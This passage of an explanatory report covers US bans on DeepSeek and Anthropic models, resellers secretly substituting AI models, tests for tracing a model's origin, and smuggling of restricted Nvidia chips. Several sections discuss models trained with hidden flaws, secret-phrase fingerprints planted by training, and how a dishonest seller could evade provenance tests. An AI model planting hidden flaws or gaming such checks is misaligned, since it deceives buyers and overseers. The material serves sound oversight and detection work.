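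South Korea limited the use of DeepSeek on officials' computers in the same month as Virginia, over worries about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times. Such a rule is easy to write and to enforce against an app, but it is much less effective against a model inside a website or office tool that the computer connects to.

### A contract clause about origin

GSA has tried to address the origin of AI through a new contract clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, the day before the DeepSeek order appeared. The clause applies when an agency buys a product, such as a chatbot or AI agent, that depends materially on a language model and handles government data. It sets requirements on origin, ownership and foreign control, and contractors must normally pass its terms to subcontractors that work on the model, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract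 Clause* (2026).

Under the clause, a prime contractor need not pass the foreign-control terms down for a "fully open" model, meaning one whose developer publishes its code and training data as well as its weights. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that this exemption doesn't cover open-weight models. DeepSeek doesn't publish its training data, so its models would count as open-weight.

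This makes some sense because an outsider with the training data can at least look for something harmful in it, though few contractors could search that much data. The relief is also limited because the prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

Nvidia wanted GSA to ignore a model's origin. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Nvidia has an interest in this because it sells AI chips to people who run models from every country. GSA accepted part of the argument and applied the subcontractors' duties only to firms that handle government data, but kept the terms on origin.

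Contractors must use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, document the vetting and collect attestations from them. They must report a material violation within 72 hours. These duties go further than Section 889, which has sellers check only what they already know, but they still rely on declarations. The clause normally leaves out AI that contractors use only internally, so it would not usually cover a programmer who uses DeepSeek to help write code.

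### When the banned developer is American

In 2026 the Defense Department used the same 2018 act against Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

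The department says it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose and that vendors can't decide this mission by mission, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. Officials also pointed to Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights, and to an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. They took the episode as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. It said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Defense News.

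On 27 February Hegseth announced that nobody doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The department later limited the ban to work on defence contracts, so a contractor could keep using Claude for its civilian customers.

### Finding Claude inside other companies' software

Claude should be easier to trace than DeepSeek. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so a contractor can't unknowingly hold a renamed copy on its own server. Every product that uses Claude has to reach it through Anthropic or a company that Anthropic has authorised, and somebody has an account and a bill for that access.

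Contractors still struggled to comply. A memo of 6 March gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify that they had removed Anthropic's products by 2 September, 180 days after the memo. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that a second memo on 2 April restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. It also reports that the Air Force issued its own instructions only on 21 May, and that on 9 July the Air Force's research laboratory asked contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products, report it through an online form by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September.

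Software companies build on one another's services, so a firm may not know that part of an application it uses sends requests to Claude. To find out, it has to ask its supplier, which may have to ask its own suppliers. Even when the firm has an accurate inventory of where it uses Claude, removing Claude can break features it relies on.

Franklin Turner, a government-contracts lawyer, said that most vendors would find it really hard to certify that Anthropic was gone from their whole supply chain (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). They might struggle, for instance, to rule out open-source code that came from Anthropic. Code written by DeepSeek poses a similar problem, except that the same contractors had been free to use Anthropic until a few weeks earlier.

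The memo allowed exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical missions with no alternative. As of 11 September, the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department controls its own classified systems and can see what runs on them. It does not appear to have published how many contractors found Claude, or whether anyone checked the reports of those that found none.

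### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the cases went to different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the older procurement law, Section 3252. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. The Defense Department could still stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

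On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. In that act, Congress defined supply-chain risk to include the risk that somebody might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch, but the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions for ever. The court also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

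Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority is right that a developer's control over new versions creates a dependence that the customer can't easily check. But the same is true of most regularly updated software, and most vendors restrict how customers may use their products. If openly enforcing such a restriction counts as manipulation, the act could cover a very wide range of suppliers, though its practical reach would depend largely on whether later secretaries use it that way.

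On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. The ban on defence work stands while the request is pending. Lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether (Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*), which would go well beyond what the law requires.

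### Should a ban cover the developer or the data?

The main argument for banning a developer's models outright is that nobody can fully inspect them. A developer could train a model to write weaker code for certain customers or to slant its answers on certain subjects, and an agency that has only the weights might never notice. An outright ban is also simpler for officials. The D.C. Circuit accepted this in Anthropic's case, approving of a "clean break" over a detailed inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. But contractors still had to carry out that inquiry themselves and report the results.

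The alternative is to ban only services that send data to a country the government distrusts. This matches most of DHS's stated reasons. Agencies can also enforce it better, because they can see which servers their computers contact and can require vendors to keep data in the United States. A vendor could still pass data on from its own servers, so the requirement would need audits. This narrower ban also wouldn't address a flaw somebody trained into the weights.

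An outright ban has its own enforcement problem, as the camera bans have shown. A cloud company that openly lists DeepSeek in its catalogue will take it down, but a vendor that has renamed the same model may keep selling it, perhaps without knowing where its supplier got it. The ban would then fall mostly on honest sellers, and the agency would lose its clearest information about which products contain DeepSeek's weights.

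China objects to such bans. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues". That objection is weak against the ban on DeepSeek's app, since a government has good reason to keep its employees' questions off servers that a rival state can search. It is stronger against a ban on model weights that run entirely on American computers, because the US government has pointed to a possible danger but published little evidence of an actual one.

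For most agencies, banning DeepSeek's own services and requiring disclosure of any model descended from its weights would address the larger risk with less burden. Banning those models outright makes more sense for systems that write code for critical infrastructure or handle sensitive investigations, where a hidden flaw could do serious harm and there are few enough systems to check each one.

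## How do AI models reach buyers under another name, and can a test identify them?

AI models reach buyers under another name when a company builds its product on somebody else's open-weight model and renames it, or when a service that sells access to one model quietly supplies another. Tests can catch many of these cases. Comparing the models' weights gives the best evidence, but a buyer usually can't see those. Tests that need only a model's answers make more mistakes, and their designers mostly assume that the seller isn't trying to evade detection.

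### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding tools, released a model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours by sending the tool's traffic through a program that displays each outgoing request. The model's internal name contained "kimi-k2p5".

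Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger said that not naming the base model had been a mistake. Robinson said that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes that quarter as a share of pretraining only. Moonshot said it was proud to provide the foundation and that Cursor had access through a commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. The remaining legal question was whether Cursor had at first given Moonshot the credit that Kimi's licence requires.

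Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi's weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, but by then the company had published its training recipe.

The name in the traffic exposed Cursor much as initials on circuit boards exposed Aventura's suppliers, but a software company can remove a name far more easily. The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again, so anyone who tried it afterwards would have learned nothing.

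The federal order against DeepSeek did not apply to Composer 2 because Cursor built it from Kimi's weights. If Cursor had started from DeepSeek's weights, the order would probably have covered Composer 2, but an agency would have had to rely on Cursor or someone like Fynn to tell it where the model came from.

US companies are increasingly turning to Chinese models to cut costs, according to Cooper (2026), in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*. Many other AI product companies were probably in Cursor's position, according to VentureBeat, because Chinese developers offered the most capable open-weight models with the loosest licences. These firms are hard to count reliably because a firm can use a Chinese model without knowing it, as Cursor's customers did. Public records of models' origins are also poor. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts about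 2.9 million of them and has a field for naming the parent model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that the field is optional, nobody verifies it, and over 60 percent of the models document no parent.

### Services that switch between models

A service can send each request to a different model. Many openly use a cheap model for easy requests and an expensive one for hard requests, which is a sensible way to save money. This becomes a problem when the service names only the expensive model. An agency might also get answers from one model during a trial and from another afterwards.

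*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six platforms that resell access to well-known models. Of the 28 endpoints tested (an endpoint is one model offered by one platform), seven gave answers inconsistent with the genuine model. Six of those seven were offered as Claude.

Cheaper versions seemed more likely to fail. Of the seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, the cheap version failed on five and the expensive version on one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cheap version failed on two platforms and the expensive version on one. On average, the cheap versions' answers differed from the genuine models' recorded answers about 16 percent of the time. The genuine models' answers differed from their earlier ones 4.3 percent of the time for Opus and 1.3 percent for Sonnet.

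Sending some requests to a cheaper model would produce these numbers, but so would using a closely related model or adding hidden instructions to the real Claude. Fang and colleagues accept that finding the cause would take other evidence.

### The shadow-API study

Most businesses use AI models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it, often to people in countries where the developer doesn't sell.

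The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences. Of the 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 had sent requests to a shadow API. Searching GitHub for the same web addresses brought the total to 17 services and 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

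They then audited eight models on each of three popular services with LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match among the models it has on record. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46 percent) matched the wrong model, and another three matched the right one poorly. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely matched a small version of GLM-4, from Zhipu, whose software is on Texas's prohibited list. On the third, the model sold as GPT-4o-mini most closely matched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher at a Texas state university who paid for GPT-5 could therefore have been using a banned developer's model.

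The 46 percent figure probably overstates how often resellers substitute models. In four of the 11 failures, the tool identified a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. Resellers have little reason to make that swap, so some of these matches may be errors.

Estimates of the tool's error rate also differ widely. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked it on six endpoints where they knew the answer, and it wrongly failed 3 percent of honest tests. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false failure. Fang and colleagues ran it on 16 genuine models and it wrongly failed five, a rate that would produce seven or eight false failures among 24 honest endpoints. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival test, but the gap is too large to ignore. The study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues is good evidence that some resellers supply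 the wrong model, but much weaker evidence of how many do. They also warn against applying the results to the other 14 services.

A service can also name the right model and still be unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent on a medical exam through Google's own service and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers, although LLMmap identified it correctly on all three. A changed setting might explain the drop, but the study could not establish the cause. Conversely, a buyer who checked only the quality of the answers could easily miss a swap between Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini, which scored 42.9 and 44.6 percent on a set of hard science questions.

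### Testing whether it is the model the seller named

The standard method for identifying a model is a two-sample test, which *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applied to AI services. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are. One simple measure, described in *DiFR* (2025), counts the positions where two answers have the same character or word fragment.

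Even two answers from the same model differ, because models choose words partly at random. The test therefore compares three averages: the similarity between pairs of answers from the trusted copy (A), between pairs from the service (B), and between one answer from each (C). The distance between the two sources is A + B − 2C, which should be close to zero if both run the same model in the same way.

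To judge whether a distance is large, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two piles and recalculate the distance, repeating the split thousands of times. If the real distance exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

The test detects any difference in the answers, including differences that honest providers introduce when they compress models to save memory, run them on different software or add their own instructions, known as system prompts. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared companies that offered the same model. They found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attributed to compression and low-level software. When Fang and colleagues varied the system prompts and other settings of genuine models, Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a substitution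 in 29 of 30 trials.

In the shadow-API researchers' own check, where the settings were better controlled, the test wrongly rejected 4.7 percent of endpoints that served the model they claimed to, and missed 18.7 percent of substitutions. The test is therefore useful for showing that nothing has changed between two services with known settings, but a failed test doesn't prove that the model is different.

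Making the test more tolerant can cause it to miss services that send only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reset the threshold to accept the range of settings honest providers use. With 200 requests, the test then never detected a service that sent 10 percent of its traffic to another model.

Newer tests try to measure something that honest providers don't change:

| Test | What it measures | Result | Main weakness |
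|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | Obscure facts that the real model always answers the same way, right or wrong | Caught 60 of 60 substitutions under varied prompts and settings, with no false alarms in 30 trials | A seller who recognises the questions can send them to the real model |
| API-TAIL | Individual answers that the named model would be very unlikely to write | At most 6.9% false alarms on each of 26 honest services; caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups | Needs the named model's weights |
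| AgentProv | Which tools the model chooses to use | Caught all 630 substitutions tried | Suits only models that use tools |

KBF relies on different models making different mistakes. If the real model consistently gives the same wrong opening year for an obscure bridge, another model probably won't give that year. Each test cost at most about $0.67 for the models Fang and colleagues tried. The test is less sensitive when a service switches only part of its traffic to another model. In simulations, a cheap substitute had to answer 15 to 34 percent of requests before two rounds of KBF caught it 95 percent of the time, and a substitute of similar quality had to answer 22 to 55 percent.

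API-TAIL scores each answer by how surprising it would be coming from the named model. It adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, such as a system prompt, then counts the answers that still look odd. But it failed completely in one realistic test, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform. *AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests could wrongly flag an honest provider, so it takes a different approach.

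All these tests start from the vendor's claim about its model. If a vendor says its assistant runs on Llama, an agency can compare it with Llama. If the vendor says only that the assistant is its own model, the agency has nothing to compare it with and has to investigate whether it descends from a banned one.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, rely on the fact that further training usually changes a model only a little. Their test has four steps:

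1. Choose random pieces of text whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. Give each piece to the product and to the suspected parent, and record how often they produce the same next word.
3. Do the same with a set of control models, which have no family connection to the product.
4. Conclude that the product descends from the suspected parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the product agrees with any of the controls.

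The significance threshold gets stricter as the number of controls grows, because more comparisons give chance more opportunities to produce a false result.

On two collections totalling over 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real descendants. On the more varied collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of descendants found from 56 to 77 percent, but lowered the share of correct positive results from 95 to 92 percent. With more data the test picks up fainter resemblances, and some of these come from similar training data rather than descent.

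### A worked example, with invented numbers

Suppose an investigator thinks that a legal assistant descends from a banned model. The investigator sends 500 prompts to the banned model, to the assistant and to several unrelated models. The unrelated models give the same next word as the banned model 45 percent of the time, and the assistant does so 60 percent of the time. (Nikolić and colleagues compare the controls with the product, not with the parent, but the reasoning is the same.)

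If the assistant were an unrelated model, its score would typically vary by chance by about 2.2 percentage points, the square root of 0.45 × 0.55 / 500. The 15-point gap is about 6.7 times that standard error. The 45 percent is itself an estimate from 500 prompts, and allowing for that raises the standard error to about 3.2 points and reduces the gap to about 4.7 standard errors. By either calculation, chance would almost never produce a gap this large.

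But the calculation rules out only chance. The assistant might agree with the banned model because both learned from a lot of legal text, whereas the controls were all general chatbots. Suppose the investigator adds an independently built legal model as a control, and it agrees with the banned model 58 percent of the time. That addition shrinks the gap to two points, less than one standard error, and the test no longer gives good evidence that the assistant is built on the banned model.

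A bad control can also make the test miss a product built on the banned model. If one of the "unrelated" models is derived from the banned one and agrees with it 65 percent of the time, the assistant's 60 percent agreement will look ordinary. Because so many models have no documented parent, an investigator can't easily rule this out.

Nikolić and colleagues measured how much the choice of controls matters by picking only four at random. On a collection of general-purpose models, 55 percent of the test's positive results were correct. On a more varied collection, which included medical and coding models, fewer than 10 percent were. A court or agency that receives a result like "6.7 standard errors" should therefore first ask which models the investigator compared with the product, and whether any of them did the same job.

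### The newest descent test

Differences in prompt format can also make descent tests fail. A raw model continues whatever text it receives, while a chatbot is built to answer questions in a set format, and the format alone changes the next word. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) found in *Stemma* that when the suspected parent was a raw model and many of the products were chatbots, four earlier tests, including that of Nikolić and colleagues, did little better than guessing. With raw prompts throughout, the earlier tests did well again.

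Their own test, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions so that the wording of the answer doesn't matter. It looks for questions that the parent model consistently gets wrong with high confidence, and that an unrelated model doesn't get wrong in the same way. It then asks the product 40 of them, changing the order of the options. In 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8 percent of related pairs at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated ones. The earlier tests identified between 7 and 19 percent at the same threshold. The related pairs included models that had been trained further, merged, compressed or distilled. In separate trials with system prompts, added documents and other changes made during use, Stemma identified 93.5 percent.

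A false-positive rate of 1 percent still matters when banned models are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency screens 1,000 products and 20 of them descend from a banned model. Stemma would correctly flag about 18 of the 20, but it would also flag about ten of the other 980, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. Zhang, Safronov and Martin say that nobody should use a score as the only basis for enforcement.

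They also assume that the seller isn't trying to evade the test. Their questions come from a public set, so a seller could train its model to answer them differently. They tested models with up to 14 billion weights, and Nikolić and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion, and Cursor then trained it heavily, so we can't tell from these results whether a descent test would have identified Composer 2.

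### Fingerprints that the developer plants

A developer can make its model easier to trace by training it to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. Anyone who knows the phrase can then try it on a suspected copy.

These fingerprints survive ordinary changes to a model fairly well. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), they still worked after compression, and most survived further training on general instructions or medical conversations. Merging the marked model with others does more damage, and according to *CTCC* (2025), the fingerprint fades as the marked model's share of the mixture falls. Planting several replies for each phrase helps. In one case from *From Construction to Injection* (2025), compression removed a reply that had accounted for nearly 40 percent of the successful detections, but another reply took its place.

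The method is of little use for enforcing a vendor ban, because the banned developer would have to plant the fingerprint and then tell the government the phrase. It is more useful to an American developer trying to prove that somebody has copied its model.

The same is true of watermarks, which are slight biases in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice but a statistical test can find. A model distilled from watermarked text picks up the bias. In *TextSeal* (2026), researchers trained a small model on a larger one's solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, and all three watermarks tested carried over to the small model. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports a similar transfer, though its test wrongly flagged models trained on unmarked text slightly more often than the intended 1 percent.

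Rewriting the answers before training on them can also weaken the watermark evidence, as can training the model further or testing it on a different subject, according to *Watermark Basins* (2026).

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, detect distillation without a watermark. They train some small models on the teacher model's reasoning and others only on correct answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles. The test detected every distilled model at a threshold meant to allow 2 percent false alarms, but they tried it with only one teacher and one type of student.

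An agency enforcing the DeepSeek order may not need any of this, since the order covers a distilled model only on a literal reading.

### Comparing the weights

Investigators who have both models' weights can compare them directly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples about 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of roughly 15 gigabytes and compares them with samples from the same positions in 37 known base models. On its similarity scale, where 1 means identical, a heavily compressed copy of one model scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

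They also tested the tool on 15 published models whose makers had documented their parentage. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, and wrongly linked none of the 107 unrelated pairs. These samples are small, and zero errors in 107 pairs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3 percent. Still, the results are much stronger evidence than similar answers from two models would be.

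The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. In one test, its estimates were within about 0.01 of the shares in the published recipe. An investigator could use it to measure DeepSeek's share of a merged model.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) presents a method for recognising models from the same company even when they weren't trained from the same base. Earlier methods could recognise two models with a shared base, but they often confused models of different sizes from one company's series with models from unrelated companies. In tests on more than 110 pairs, the new method separated these groups much more clearly. It could help enforce a ban on everything a company makes, including a model whose exact parent was never published.

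A dispute in July 2025 also showed that a similarity score between two models is hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models. An anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE correlated at 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and the analysis disappeared from the web. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until somebody showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. No neutral body was ready to repeat the analysis.

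| Change to the model | Two-sample test | Descent test using answers | Comparison of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | May report a difference | Usually still finds the parent | Finds the parent |
| New system prompt | Often reports a difference | Stemma still finds most parents | Unaffected, since the weights stay the same |
| Further training | Reports a difference | Usually finds the parent, less often after heavy training | Finds the parent in most known cases |
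| Merging | Reports a difference | Often finds a parent | Can estimate each parent's share |
| Distillation | Reports a difference | Sometimes finds the teacher | Finds nothing, because no weights carry over |
| Deliberate disguise | Uncertain | Largely untested | Beats some measures, so investigators combine several |

Weight comparison works on published models, but a vendor that sells access through an app keeps its weights private. An agency could make it a condition of the contract that an independent laboratory inspects them. The laboratory would compare the vendor's weights with those of banned models, then run a two-sample test to check that the live service uses the weights it inspected. It could require the same settings for the live service and the inspected copy, which would avoid most of the false alarms. As with cleared drones, the result would apply only to one version, and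 AI vendors update their models much more often than drone makers change a radio.

### Signed model files

A publisher can digitally sign a model file. Software calculates a short code from the whole file, and the publisher encrypts that code with a private key. Anyone can then use the publisher's public key to check that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a common format for signatures.

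If a hospital downloads an American model from a file-sharing site, a valid signature shows that nobody altered the file on the way. Signatures don't help much against renaming, because any further training produces a new file, which the new seller signs. A signature on Composer 2 would have proved that the file came from Cursor, but not that the model was built on Kimi. Similarly, when a relabelled camera has its own FCC ID, the record is genuine but identifies only the applicant.

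A signature also covers only a file, so it doesn't show which model a service used to answer a particular request. Secure hardware could help, because some processors have a protected area that can prove which program and model it is running. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite work that tested this for AI services. But the seller has to install the hardware and let customers check it, and the operator of a shadow API has no reason to do either.

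### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists what went into an AI product, such as the base model, training data, software and licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software parts lists, now have sections for AI. As with a hardware bill of materials, the seller fills in the list.

The list solves a real problem when the seller is honest. Cursor knew it had used Kimi and said so within hours of Fynn's post, so it would probably have named Kimi on a form that asked for the base model. GSA's new contract clause already requires contractors to collect declarations from their AI subcontractors, so naming the base model would add little work.

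But an honest firm that downloads a model with an empty parent field may only be able to write that it doesn't know the model's origin. Agencies could refuse products whose base model nobody can name. That would make the seller responsible for finding out, but it would also exclude some lawful products.

A dishonest seller can list another developer's model as "our own model". As with a hardware list, the false entry could help prosecutors, but they would need evidence to contradict it. A near-perfect match between the two models' weights would be strong evidence, while a high score on a descent test would be better used as grounds for demanding to see the weights.

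## How do restricted AI chips reach buyers who may not have them?

Restricted AI chips mostly reach banned buyers through sales that look lawful. A company that is allowed to buy the chips orders them, misstates who will use them, and sends them on to China. Export officials call this diversion.

Smugglers of restricted AI chips hide where the chips are going, whereas sellers of banned cameras hide where the cameras were made. The chipmaker is trusted and the buyer is banned, so opening the product to confirm that Nvidia designed the chip won't help.

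### Who may have which chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. Exporters need a licence to send them to China or any other country under an American arms embargo, more than 20 in all. Since November 2023 they have also needed one to supply a company anywhere if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. BIS restated this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

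Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American customers' orders and that shipments to China won't exceed half of what American customers have received. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, but these tests confirm only how powerful the chips are, not where they go afterwards.

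The rule treats a Chinese company's foreign offices more strictly than its head office. For example, a company's Beijing headquarters can get case-by-case review for an H200, while its Singapore subsidiary still faces a presumption of denial.

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were slow to start. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). China also requires import licences, and it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping to China after sales of $2.4 billion (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

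Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion there. It exempts buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. It also restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies, and formally cancels a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

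| Buyer | Licence for an H200, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company in Beijing | Needed; BIS decides case by case |
| That company's subsidiary in Singapore | Needed; BIS presumes it will refuse |
| A Singaporean company in Singapore | Needed since 19 November |
| An American company's data centre in Singapore | Generally not needed, but the exporter must report the sale |
| A Chinese-owned company in California | Not needed while the chips stay in the United States |

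The last row matters more than it may seem. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips on to companies in Southeast Asia. The new rule should catch many such sales, but the exemption for American buyers could leave a gap. The exemption depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, so a firm that a Chinese citizen owns and runs from Los Angeles could qualify.

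### The route a server takes

Nvidia sells most of its advanced chips to companies that build them into servers. A server may then pass through a distributor, a buyer and a freight company before it reaches a data centre. At each stage the seller knows its own customer but relies on that customer's word about where the hardware goes next.

| Who handles the server | What they can see | What a smuggler can falsify |
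|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Which server maker bought the chips | Little, since the first sale is usually genuine |
| Server maker or distributor | The buyer's name, order and stated use | The final user |
| Newly formed buyer | Everything | It may exist only to place the order |
| Freight company | Boxes and shipping papers | The description of the goods |
| Warehouse in a third country | Boxes and the next address | Labels, serial numbers and the next address |
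| Inspector | Machines on racks | The machines themselves |

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 that follow much the same path, with shell companies and false paperwork. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) also describes transit through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

### A guilty plea in Texas

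The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and their destination. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments back to China.

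Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation. According to the charges, buyers told suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", a company that apparently did not exist. The shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts. One of the men allegedly helped invent a story for officials who had detained some of the equipment.

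These smugglers allegedly removed Nvidia's name because customs officers would recognise it, whereas a camera brand removes Dahua's because customers might object to it.

In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. They said the company started soon after chip licensing began and sent at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The freight companies did not appear to have paid for the shipments. The money came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company. Bank records are useful evidence in such cases because a smuggler can relabel a shipment much more easily than it can get a freight company to pay for the goods.

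### The Super Micro charges

The largest case is still only an accusation. In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert at least $2.5 billion worth of servers containing American AI technology to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. Prosecutors didn't name the chips involved.

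In August, Taiwanese prosecutors brought a case that looks related, indicting nine people for allegedly forging documents to cover up exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. The nine reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* identifies the servers' chip as the B300, which is much more powerful than the H200.

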